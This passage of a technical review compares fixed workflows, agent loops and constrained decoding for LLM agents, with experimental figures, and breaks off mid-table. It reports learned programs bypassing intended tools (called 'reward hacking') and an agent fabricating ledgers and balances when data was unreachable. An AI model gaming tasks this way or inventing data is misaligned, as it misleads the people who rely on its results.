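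Faulty tool calls also reduced the loop's scores. The researchers report that calls often failed because the model got the syntax or the arguments wrong. On seven tasks the loop scored lower than the single call, which used the same prompt and no tools. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek's models wrote their tool calls in a format that the surrounding software did not recognise, so every loop using them scored zero. That fault cannot have affected all the runs in the main table, since most of the loop's scores there are well above zero.

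A current frontier model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, since DeepSeek-V3.1 dates from 2025 and is well behind the best models of October 2026. But a better model would also improve the steps inside a workflow, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would close. Hand-tuning also reduces the errors, but it is slow and can be expensive. Some badly planned runs of the loop on the RuleArena tasks cost hundreds of dollars.

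The benchmarks also favour workflows because their inputs are regular. The test cases in each benchmark have the same form as the practice cases, so the workflow covers nearly all of them. If one case in eight fell outside the workflow in real use and counted as a failure, the workflow's average would drop from 64 to 56 percent. Its lead over the loop would then disappear, assuming the loop did as well on the unusual cases as on the others.

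### Workflows that a model writes

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model can do the weeks of engineering that may account for most of the benefit. They tried two methods on eight of the tasks. In the first, a strong coding model is given the available tools and some records of successful runs, then writes a Python workflow. Cases that the workflow declines go to a single model call. In the second, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly edits a workflow after reading its code, costs and a sample of its failures. The system keeps an edit if accuracy rises on the training cases, or if it stays the same there and rises on a second set.

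The hand-built workflows averaged 55 percent on these eight tasks, while the learned ones averaged between 62 and 76 percent at a broadly similar cost per case. Much of the gain came from three tasks (Meeting, Trip and NBA) that turned out not to need a model. For these tasks, the learning methods produced programs, some hundreds of steps long, that extracted the facts by pattern matching and then searched for a solution. Several versions raised accuracy on Trip from 21 percent to between 97 and 100 percent and cost almost nothing to run.

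The researchers call this "reward hacking", because the programs bypass the tools that the designer meant them to use. One could also call it an ideal result for bounding, since a deterministic program solved problems on which the model usually failed. But such a program relies on the test cases being worded regularly enough for pattern matching, so it might fail when a customer describes a trip in an unusual way.

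On the other five tasks, the hand-built workflows average 64 percent. The first method, using the hand-built tools, averages 62 percent, and the best version of the second averages 70 percent. The 70 percent is probably too high, because Kumar and colleagues report each of the second method's scores from whichever round of editing did best on the evaluation cases. Choosing results this way can be misleading. In a separate search over system designs, the design that did best on medical calculations got 78 percent of 50 validation cases right but only 42 percent of 300 test cases.

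The learned tools make it possible to compare a loop and a workflow that both start without hand-built parts. A model labels the reasoning steps in past runs, merges similar labels and turns the most common steps into pseudo-tools. On the same five tasks, a loop using these tools averaged 64 percent accuracy at $2.41 per 100 cases, while a learned workflow that started from them averaged 67 percent at $0.59. The accuracy figures are too close to separate, especially as the workflow's is a best-round score. The loop cost about four times as much because it can keep calling tools and has to resend the growing record of the run to the model at each step. Across all eight tasks, it averaged $11.17 per 100 cases, mainly because the basketball rules task cost $68.40.

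### Replacing a model call with code that may abstain

Kumar and colleagues also used a coding model to replace individual steps. They recorded the inputs and outputs of one pseudo-tool during earlier runs, and the coding model wrote several Python functions to reproduce those outputs. The system tested the functions on the recorded cases and returned the best function's failures to the coding model for another round.

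A function may abstain when it doesn't recognise an input, and the workflow then makes the original model call. If the function instead gives a wrong answer, nothing corrects it. The system therefore adopts a function only if it rarely makes such errors on cases held back from training. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the coding model, 12 pseudo-tools in 7 of 13 benchmarks passed these checks.

In the refund workflow, such a function might read the customer's reason for returning an item, recognise "arrived cracked" and "arrived broken" as damage, and leave "it's not quite what I pictured" to the model. If it answered 70 percent of messages, the step would need 70 percent fewer model calls. But those are the easy messages, which the model would seldom get wrong. If the function got 2 percent of them wrong, it would add errors to 1.4 percent of all messages. A developer should therefore compare the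 function's error rate with the model's rate on the same messages, because comparing it with the model's average over all messages would make the function look better than it is.

This method is a gradual form of compiled AI. Developers can start with model calls, collect real cases and replace only the steps that turn out to be regular. The model still handles the rest, so the workflow can still handle the same range of cases.

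### Detailed instructions as a weaker bound

Restricting an agent with longer instructions takes much less work than building a workflow. In a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) tested this approach on 12 office tasks, such as preparing a tax summary or checking the beneficiaries of a trust. The agent used GPT-4o and worked in a simulated company with a document store, customer database, chat and issue tracker. Each task had a vague brief and a detailed one.

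For the trust task, the vague brief was to find discrepancies between the database and the trust deed. The detailed brief gave the locations of local copies of both, listed five steps, added a column for the difference and included an instruction to upload the result. Programs then checked the files and figures against several checkpoints per task.

| Brief | Tasks fully completed | Checkpoints passed | Average steps | Average cost |
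|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2 of 12 | 24 of 49 (49.0%) | 10.8 | $0.137 |
| Detailed | 4 of 12 | 34 of 49 (69.4%) | 12.3 | $0.124 |

The agent completed only two more tasks with the detailed brief, which could easily be chance. The checkpoints are more informative. When combining assets from several files, the agent passed one checkpoint in five with the vague brief, because it never opened the source files, and all five with the detailed brief. On expense categorisation, the detailed brief cut the number of steps from 20 to 9 and the cost by two thirds, without improving the score. It brought no gain in checkpoints on tasks that required work across several systems, such as arranging a meeting with a colleague. The agent still failed to send messages or update the calendar, and a better description of the task did not fix its access to those systems.

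Much of what the detailed brief added was information, and an agent that knows where a file is will do better even if it is still free to look elsewhere. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of restricting the agent from the effect of telling it more.

Milsom's results do show why instructions are a weaker bound than code. Milsom designed the detailed briefs to forbid invented data, yet the agent still sometimes made up ledgers or balances when it could not reach the real ones, though less often than before. It also made mistakes with tax bands under both kinds of brief. In a fixed workflow, code would load the ledger and stop if the file were missing, so the model could not invent a balance at that step. A tested function would calculate the tax.

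### Schema-checked tools in a physics simulation

Another option is to let the agent choose its steps but give it better tools, with code that checks each tool's inputs before it runs. *HEPTAPOD* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) did this for particle physics. The agent, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B, had to simulate a hypothetical particle called a leptoquark at three masses. This meant converting a description of the particle into a usable model, generating collisions, simulating the spray of particles that follows, grouping those particles into jets and working out the leptoquark's mass from the debris. A run succeeded if the results peaked within 10 percent of the correct mass in all three cases.

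One version of the agent had specialised tools for these stages. Code checked the type of each argument and returned a short structured error if something was wrong. The other version had only a command line, file access and Python. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave this version the locations of the physics programs and working examples of how to launch them.

The agent with specialised tools succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, and the other agent in none. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. But the better agent is still far from dependable, with an estimated probability of only 0.29 that three runs all succeed (pass^3).

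The failures had two main causes. Without the specialised tools, the agent had to send entire scripts inside its tool calls, and GPT-OSS-120B made formatting errors in these calls in 9 of the 10 runs. The software prompted the model up to twice to correct the call, but about half of these errors still ended the run. In runs that completed the simulation, the agent calculated the mass incorrectly and produced distributions that were empty or collapsed to zero.

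The 7-to-0 result doesn't show how much the schema checks contributed. The specialised tools also contain working code written by physicists and produce intermediate files that make the last calculation easier. An agent with the same tools but no checks might have done almost as well. Menzo and colleagues expect the tools to improve capability less for stronger models, which can write long scripts without formatting errors, but argue that the tools would still make results easier to reproduce and audit.

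They think a tool is worth building for an operation that recurs, has stable inputs and outputs, wraps outside software or must give identical results each time. A reviewer should also be able to judge a call without reading any code. For one-off work, such as a plot whose form nobody knows in advance, they let the agent write code and accept that someone must check it on every run. Even in their successful runs, the agent wrote code to draw the final histogram.

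### Web workflows learned from failed runs

Websites are difficult to automate with a fixed script because their layouts change and unexpected windows appear. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle way between a script and an agent that acts freely. The system makes an agent attempt a task and several variations of it, usually five times each. Variations of a flight search, for example, might change the cities, the type of ticket and the website. A model then extracts the main steps and ways of recovering from problems from the successful runs, and uses the failed runs to derive conditions to check before or after particular steps, such as whether the form shows the right number of passengers.

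The result is a written workflow that a web agent follows. At each check, the system takes a screenshot and asks a model whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent tries the recorded remedy up to three times, then asks the user for help. This is a looser bound than a fixed workflow, because a model both carries out the steps and judges the checks.

Liu and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on 15 kinds of web task.

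| What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 24.2% |
| The task and a record of one successful run | 41.4% |
| The task and a plan learned from successful runs | 48.6% |
| A learned workflow with checks and retries, but no recorded remedies | 50.1% |
| The full workflow, with checks and recorded remedies | 70.1% |

In the fourth row, checks and retries without the remedies hardly improved on the plan, because the agent tended to repeat its first mistake. It also needed to know what had worked before. This result contradicts the assumption, common in calculations about retries, that each new attempt has an independent chance of success.

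The exact figures are uncertain because a GPT-4o judge decided whether each run had succeeded, and it agreed with a human on only 78 percent of a sample of 45. The test also used the same families of task from which the system had learned its workflows, so it shows that the workflows can be reused on similar tasks but not how well they would work on a redesigned website. For six tasks in a related user study, learning would have taken between 15 and 53 minutes of agent time per workflow if the runs had taken place one after another. A user who repeats the same search every week might soon recover that time, but someone booking a single flight would not.

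### A team that moved control back to the agent

The agents and workflows in these experiments ran on models from 2024 or 2025, and a fixed order of steps may be less useful with a stronger model. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a case from September 2026. AgentX develops models for industrial recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. Its research agent originally called language models within a sequence of reading, checking and repair steps that engineers had written. As new research papers and business requirements came in, engineers kept having to add branches to the code that decided what to read or fix.

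The team moved those decisions into an agent loop, which in effect removed the bound on control flow. The model now chooses which evidence to inspect and how to revise its proposal. The bounds on authority remain, since code still controls permissions, budgets, output checks and delivery, and the same independent auditor reviews the proposals.

After the change, the agent could keep reading without settling on a proposal, carry too much material forward, or reopen a broad investigation after a minor comment from the auditor. The team responded by separating exploration from revision, so the agent must first submit a complete proposal and then address only the issue that prevents its approval. The development report has no measured comparison, so it can't show whether the new version succeeds more often or costs less. It does fit the coverage argument that when each new case needs its own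 branch, engineers can spend more effort maintaining the workflow than they save by making it predictable.

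## Experiments on repeatability

An agent that completes a task once may fail the same task on another run. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36 percent. Restricting where the model acts might narrow this gap, because it leaves the model fewer decisions that could vary between runs.

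### How much of the variation is noise

Wiedmann and colleagues tested a coding agent and found that 54 percent of the variation in scores came from repetition, excluding runs that scored little better than a trivial answer. With those runs included, the share rises to about 61 percent. It would have been smaller if the configurations had differed more, so it doesn't carry over directly to other systems.

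Noise also depended on the task. Wiedmann and colleagues measured consistency on a scale where 1 means that repeated runs always agree about whether the agent beat a trivial answer. The agent's consistency was 0.99 when it had to train a model to recognise promoters, which are stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, but only 0.73 when it had to estimate the redshift of galaxies, a guide to their distance, from images. Configurations that performed better also varied less from run to run, so a change that makes an agent more accurate may also make it more consistent.

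The same experiments compared two ways of getting an agent to check its work. Prompts requesting verification, some very firmly worded, raised the share of runs in which the agent compared its answer with reference data only from 19 to 22 percent. In about three quarters of runs, the agent checked only the format. Adding a tool that scored the answer against the correct solution roughly tripled the share of runs with a real check, regardless of the prompt. Scores rose on every task for both models that had the tool, though runs took longer and cost more. This supports building checks into the system instead of requesting them in prompts, but the tool had access to the correct answers, which a deployed system rarely has.

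Some variation comes from the software the agent operates. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed one source of this variation by restoring 23 business applications to the same starting state before every run. Its 106 tasks usually take more than 100 steps. In the published results from May 2026, the strongest model fully completed fewer than 4 percent of the tasks, although the leading models earned about 44 percent of the available credit for partial progress. On tasks this hard, researchers need the partial scores to see how much the runs differ.

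### Randomness, unclear instructions and unstable plans

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues separated three possible causes of unreliability: randomness during the run, ambiguity in the instructions, and differences in the strategy the agent chooses. To test the effect of randomness, they set the temperature of three small open models to zero and used software that keeps a model's arithmetic the same regardless of what else the machine is processing. In another condition, the model also wrote one plan for each task and reused it on every run.

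The table compares average success with pass^3. The last column divides pass^3 by average success to isolate consistency.

| Model | Setting | Average success | pass^3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Random sampling | 32.9% | 22.2% | 0.67 |
| | No random sampling | 29.3% | 16.6% | 0.57 |
| | No random sampling, fixed plan | 31.3% | 21.9% | 0.70 |
| OpenCUA | Random sampling | 22.6% | 12.5% | 0.55 |
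| | No random sampling | 25.9% | 18.0% | 0.69 |
| | No random sampling, fixed plan | 26.2% | 18.8% | 0.72 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Random sampling | 25.3% | 15.2% | 0.60 |
| | No random sampling | 29.0% | 20.5% | 0.71 |
| | No random sampling, fixed plan | 26.4% | 16.9% | 0.64 |

Removing random sampling helped two models and harmed the third, and results still varied a good deal between runs. The ratio would be 1 if the agent and the computer behaved identically on every run. The remaining differences probably come mostly from the desktop, where a window may load slightly later on one run than on another. Stronger models are also sensitive to such details. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of every three runs, pass^3 fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fell less for GPT-5 and hardly at all for Kimi 2.5.

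*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives a clearer example of how removing randomness can worsen performance. Setting the temperature to zero lowered the success rate of a coding agent using the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, while the standard deviation of its score between runs stayed at 1.0 point. Temperature zero did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six combinations of model and surrounding software, and in some it increased it.

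Reusing a plan raised the ratio for all three desktop models compared with ordinary sampling, but it didn't reliably raise pass^3. The restriction was also weak, because the plan was part of the prompt and the agent could depart from it. If the plan was poor, the agent received the same poor advice every time.

Clearer instructions had a more dependable effect. Rewriting the tasks to state what would count as success, without explaining how to achieve it, raised GPT-5's average success from 57.6 to 68.1 percent and its pass^3 from 45.4 to 57.6 percent. Claude and Kimi also improved on both measures, but by less. Kimi's ratio fell from 0.70 to 0.69, so it improved by succeeding more often, not by being more consistent. The rewritten instructions drew on the program that graded the tasks, so they gave the agent unusually good information about the grading criteria. Developers of a fixed workflow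 also have to decide what counts as success when they define a finished case.

Explaining failures to the agent produced the largest gains. In one condition, a simulated user told the agent what was wrong after a failed attempt and let it try again up to five times. In a comparison condition, the agent learned only that it had failed.

| Model | Original task, pass^3 | Retries after a bare rejection, pass^3 | Retries with an explanation, pass^3 |
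|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

This suggests that in a propose-verify-commit design, a rejection should include the reason. But the simulated user had access to the grader's verdict, so the experiment shows only the value of an excellent exit check, which is better than most developers can write.

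The researchers also derived plans from successes and failures on earlier runs of the same task, starting from the clarified instructions. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 57.6 to 65.1 percent and Kimi's from 38.2 to 42.4 percent. Claude's fell from 67.3 to 63.2 percent after the first round, then rose to 66.2 percent after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude's tendency to solve tasks with code led to changes that the model reviewing its runs could not see, which made the plans incomplete. A fixed plan can therefore improve reliability, but only if a good one can be identified.

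### A direct test on regulated tasks

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) compared a free agent with versions bounded by code. In one task, the agent had to calculate the expected credit loss on 12 loans, four of which contained deliberate errors. In the other, it had to classify ten contract clauses by keyword. Both tasks always have the same four steps: load the data, validate it, calculate or classify, and report. Dhage used two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, and ran each version 100 times on each task with each model.

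The first bounded version moved through a fixed list of states and required the model to call one particular tool in each. Code checked the output, allowed a limited number of retries and stopped the run if they all failed. The second version, which Dhage calls structured planning, also required the model to submit a plan listing each state and its tool. Code compared the plan with the permitted sequence before any tool ran. If the plan didn't match, the model had to submit a new one, up to twice.

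Dhage's strictest measure is the share of runs whose complete record exactly matches the most common record for that version.

| Task and model | Free agent | Fixed steps and tools | With a checked plan as well | Success with a checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% | 100% |

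Fixing the steps and tools improved one result significantly, worsened two and had no clear effect on the fourth. Dhage reports p-values of 0.006 for the improvement and of 0.038 and below 0.001 for the two declines. An ordinary comparison of two proportions gives weaker evidence, with p-values of about 0.07, 0.08 and 0.01, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Adding the plan check brought three of the four combinations to 100 percent. Dhage claims this for all four in the abstract, but in the detailed results Qwen twice failed to call a required tool on the loan task.

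Dhage then examined which parts of the records differed. The tools, the order of states and the final output were almost identical across successful runs, even for the free agent. The differences were in the plan, which the model wrote in ordinary text before starting work. One run might list "load_document" and another "Load Document", and the strict measure counted them as different. The bounded version could therefore appear worse than the free agent just because its runs split more evenly between two spellings.

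When a plan passes the check, the system records a standard version of it and discards the model's wording, so that wording can no longer affect the score. The controller had already fixed the steps and their tools, so apparently only one plan could pass. A programmer could have written that plan once and avoided the model call. Mandl and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that checking the plan removed the remaining variation in most configurations. That is correct by Dhage's measure, but most of that variation would not have counted under their own deterministic envelope, because no later step depends on a plan's exact wording.

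The agents succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of runs before the plan check was added and in 98 to 100 percent with it, so accuracy did not fall, but it had little room to improve. Even 100 successes in 100 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. Dhage also describes an earlier system, R-LAM, which fixed the order of steps in a scientific workflow. The reported results showed no variation in its traces and no loss of accuracy, but they came from a single workflow and roughly five to ten runs.

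The token counts and running times are more informative. With both models, the version with the plan check used 15 to 17 percent fewer tokens than the free agent. The fixed steps and tools accounted for the whole saving, since the plan check itself added tokens. With the plan check, Qwen finished 14 to 25 percent faster than it did as a free agent, while Gemma took 41 to 47 percent longer. Dhage suggests that Gemma needed more attempts to produce a valid plan, but did not count the attempts. The figures also imply that Gemma was already about 19 to 23 percent slower with fixed steps and tools alone, so rejected plans can explain at most part of the delay. Both models ran on a third-party service, which adds noise to the timings.

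Neither task required judgement or had a branch that depended on what the agent found. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about work in which a free agent's actions change from run to run.

### When different paths lead to the same result

Dhage's spelling differences are an extreme case of a common problem, which is that two runs can differ in many ways nobody downstream would notice. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured several kinds of difference separately. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same request. The tasks included finding a contact, scheduling a meeting and valuing stock.

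The models usually chose similar tools in a similar order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The arguments they gave to those tools, such as search terms and dates, were less similar, averaging 0.69. Their final replies matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time, even when they had used the same tools in the same order. A test that compares the wording of replies would therefore report a different result on almost every run.

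Yagubyan then compared these differences with correctness. Model-task pairs with highly consistent tool sequences were correct 90.2 percent of the time, against 61.2 percent for the rest. Consistency of arguments did not significantly predict correctness, probably because many of the variations were equivalent. For instance, a contact search that ignores capitalization returns the same person for "Alice" and "alice".

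The link between tool sequences and correctness is partly built into the scoring, since a run counted as correct only if it used all the tools that Yagubyan considered necessary. Hard tasks may also cause both inconsistency and failure. The finding on arguments needs even more care, because an average across search terms, message wording and dates can hide the few arguments that matter a great deal, which are the ones that code should check. In the refund example, a refund of £20 differs from one of £200 in only one argument.

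Ambiguous requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", reduced the similarity of arguments from 0.72 to 0.52 and of tool sequences from 0.89 to 0.79. Yagubyan concludes that better task descriptions improve consistency more than changing the model does. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four ambiguous tasks, but its direction agrees with the desktop experiments.

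*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* draws on a much larger sample, 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 programming tasks. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1 percent of the text they produced, but the pass@5 and pass^5 figures imply that the outcomes often agreed.

| Agent | All five runs succeed | All five fail | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, with a minimal scaffold | 49.1% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
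| DeepSWE-preview, with the scaffold used in its training | 15.5% | 47.1% | 37.4% |

Devstral-2's five runs all had the same outcome on about 73 percent of tasks, even though they took different paths almost from the start. DeepSWE-preview's runs had the same outcome on about 63 percent, but on most of those tasks every run failed.

In the mixed cases, a tiny difference between runs could change the outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes two temperature-zero runs that were identical for 93 tokens. The model then wrote in one run that it would "search" for a piece of code, and in the other that it would "check" the source. The first run looked in a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole folder and fixed the fault. Mandl and colleagues cite the paper to show that different paths can lead to the same result. The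 paper itself emphasizes that small differences can lead to opposite results, and the figures support both claims.

This favours checking a bounded system's results over forcing every run along one path. An exit check that ran the program's tests would have caught the broken change however the model arrived at it. A fixed path would be more useful when the steps along the way have consequences, such as sending an email.

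### Variation between generated agents

Developers can also restrict how a model builds an agent. Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, did this at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They started with ten business processes drawn in BPMN, a standard notation for diagrams of tasks and decisions. Their specialist system splits a diagram into steps, generates and tests the code for each tool, and assembles an agent through a set procedure. They compared it with Roo and Cline, two general coding agents that could build the agent in any way.

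Each system produced ten working agents per process. The researchers tested all 300 agents on cases covering every route through the diagrams, about 30,500 cases in total. A run counted as exact if the agent used all the prescribed tools, in the right order, and no others.

| System that built the agents | Exact runs | Coefficient of variation between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 57.7% | 0.63 |
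| Cline | 48.6% | 0.86 |
| Roo | 38.1% | 1.05 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. Here it measures how much separately generated agents differ from one another, not how much one agent varies when it repeats a case. It also rises when the average falls, even if the standard deviation stays the same. Multiplying the coefficients by the overall averages gives standard deviations of roughly 36 percentage points for the specialist system, 42 for Cline and 40 for Roo. On this rough calculation, the specialist system still varies least, but by a much smaller margin, and Roo no longer varies more than Cline.

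The specialist system used about 55,000 tokens per successful agent, compared with more than a million for either alternative. Its successful agents needed no repairs, while those from the alternatives needed about two rounds on average. However, 17 of its 117 attempts failed to produce a working agent, the same number as for Cline.

All three systems produced agent loops, so nothing enforced the order of steps when the agents ran. Borman and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed graph could execute these processes. They chose loops because a loop can adapt to corrected inputs and changing conditions, and because people who don't program can edit its instructions. With loops, even the best agents followed the prescribed sequence exactly in only 58 percent of runs, although the diagram and the inputs fully determined the route and a correct fixed workflow would have followed it every time.

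Variation between agents matters most to a company that regenerates them whenever a process changes. A company that builds an agent once can generate ten, test them all and deploy the best.

### Whether the bounds reduced variation

None of these experiments clearly shows that fixing the order of steps made important results more consistent. In Dhage's tasks, the free agents already did nearly the same thing each time, so the bounds had little to improve. The clearest gains in repeatable success came from better instructions and informative feedback. Neither is itself a bound, although a gate could deliver the feedback.

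Several of the restrictions moved variation instead of removing it. Dhage's plan check moved differences in wording out of the record. Retries turn some failures into delays, because one run may pass a check on the first attempt and another may need three. Generating an agent in advance moves the variation to a stage where developers can test for it. Any of these changes can be worthwhile, since a shop, for example, would rather have waiting times vary than refunds. But measuring only the final record will miss the variation that moved elsewhere.

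The studies of bounds and randomness all reported both consistency and some form of accuracy. A stronger test would compare a fixed workflow with a free agent on tasks where the free agent's results vary. OSWorld has many such tasks. The GPT-5 agent succeeded on some but not all of its ten attempts at about 42 percent of OSWorld's tasks. The test should score the final state of the computer, so that differences in wording don't count.

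## Experiments that restrict the form of the output

The narrowest kind of bound lets the model work out its own answer and restricts only the form of that answer. Constrained decoding can guarantee the form, but researchers have argued since 2024 about whether it also makes models reason worse.

### How constrained decoding works

In constrained decoding, a program called a parser runs alongside the model and tracks how far the text has progressed through a grammar. The parser's state determines which tokens are legal next. The software masks all the others, which means setting their probabilities to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

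P′(t) = P(t) / Z if token t is legal, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability the model gave to legal tokens. The software picks a token from the rescaled probabilities, the parser moves to its next state, and the process repeats.

Suppose the refund workflow accepts only two reasons, "damaged" and "arrived late", and a customer writes that her kettle came cracked. For the first token, the model gives "damaged" a probability of 0.3 and "arrived" 0.7, because its most likely phrase is "arrived cracked". The mask changes nothing at this step because both tokens are allowed. After "arrived", the model gives "cracked" a probability of 0.98 and "late" 0.02. Only "late" is allowed, so rescaling raises its probability to 0.02/0.02 = 1.

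| Label | No mask | Token-by-token mask | Probability among complete legal labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| damaged | 30% | 30% | 95.5% |
| arrived late | 1.4% | 70% | 4.5% |
| arrived cracked | 68.6% | 0% | 0% |

Every record now has a valid form, but 70 percent of them are false, and at temperature zero all of them would be. The last column shows the model's own probabilities, conditioned on the label being legal. Sampling exactly from that distribution is impractical for real grammars, though several methods approximate it.

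Real models also produce valid records with false contents. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models wrote valid JSON (a common text format for records with named fields) more than 84 percent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 percent of the values right. In a test of three models on 115 audio items, asking the provider to enforce the schema changed the accuracy of the values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

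In the same test, enforcement reduced GPT-5.4's share of valid JSON from 86.9 to 80.8 percent, so a provider's guarantee may not hold in practice. It can fail when a model uses up its token budget on reasoning before it reaches the answer, according to *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026). A schema also can't express some requirements. *Prove What You Can* (2026) has models write out logical arguments and needs ordinary code to confirm that each step cites an earlier one.

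### The dispute over lost reasoning

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared answers in ordinary text, in JSON requested by the prompt, and in "JSON mode", where the software enforces the format. The tasks included GSM8K (school mathematics problems), joining the last letters of several words, and DDXPlus, where the model chooses a diagnosis from 49 diseases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

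| Task | Model | Ordinary text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last letters | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last letters | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
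| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| DDXPlus | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning but can help classification, where a short list of permitted answers prevents some errors. The order of the output fields may be a simpler explanation for the worst scores. They found that on the last-letter task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to answer before it could reason. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0 percent on GSM8K when instructed only to use JSON, and 23.4 percent when the fields were also specified.

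In November 2024, Kurt published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, for .txt, which sells software for structured output. According to dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, he objected to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of a language model to extract the answers. That article calls the rebuttal compelling but does not conclude that structured output is harmless.

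### Separating the prompt from the mask

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format such as JSON in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it with a mask during decoding. The study ran the same prompts with and without the mask, using four formats and six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Asking for a format reduced accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask reduced it by a further 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without the mask.

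Asking for structured output probably does harm by shortening the reasoning. The structured answer was shorter than the free one in 71 percent of pairs. Right answers most often became wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored no lower on average when the prompt asked for a format. But when the software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, another format with named fields, its mathematics score fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Enforcing JSON caused no such drop, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output focused on JSON.

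Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that a mask on the answer can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is legal. Under the mask, the probability of the correct answer is its original probability divided by the values of Z along its path, and no Z exceeds 1. In the kettle example, "damaged" stays at 30 percent. The proof counts "arrived cracked" as wrong because the software can't use it, although a person would understand it. The proof also doesn't cover a mask that applies during the reasoning, which Nguyen and colleagues accept could help or harm.

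In these experiments on open models, masked output did at least as well as unmasked output with the same prompt and format. Some of the gains are misleadingly large. Masking raised Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K from 0 to 86.7 percent, but the scoring rejected correct JSON wrapped in a Markdown code block, which ordinary software could remove.

Accuracy also improved when the rules carried information about the answer. On the last-letter task with four names, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6 percent with or without a mask that enforced only the format. Requiring exactly four letters raised this to 71.0 percent. In one case, the model correctly listed o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya" without the mask. The stricter mask prevented the answer from ending there, and the model added the missing letter.

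*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite of Lee and colleagues' result. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models, while enforcing the grammar lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The gpt-oss-20b figure is noisy, but the Llama drop is too large to dismiss. It does not necessarily contradict the proof, since a mask that also covers the reasoning can lower accuracy this much. An early score of 0.272 for Qwen turned out to come from cutting the model's reasoning short, so a fault in the set-up can easily be mistaken for an effect of the grammar. It is therefore sensible to compare masked and unmasked accuracy on the exact model that a system will use.

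### Reasoning first, then a fixed form

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains why a very strict grammar can limit any standard language model. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model must reach its answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Computer scientists believe that some problems, such as whether a route connects two points in a large network, need more sequential steps than that. Written reasoning supplies the extra steps, so a grammar that permits reasoning before the answer removes the limit. The proof covers only grammars with a finite number of possible outputs.

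CRANE puts this into practice by switching the mask on when the model produces the marker << and off when it produces >>. The prompt contains an instruction to put formulas between these markers, and the model writes freely everywhere else. Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems whose answers are formulas. The table shows the percentage of correct formulas.

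| Model | Masked throughout | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
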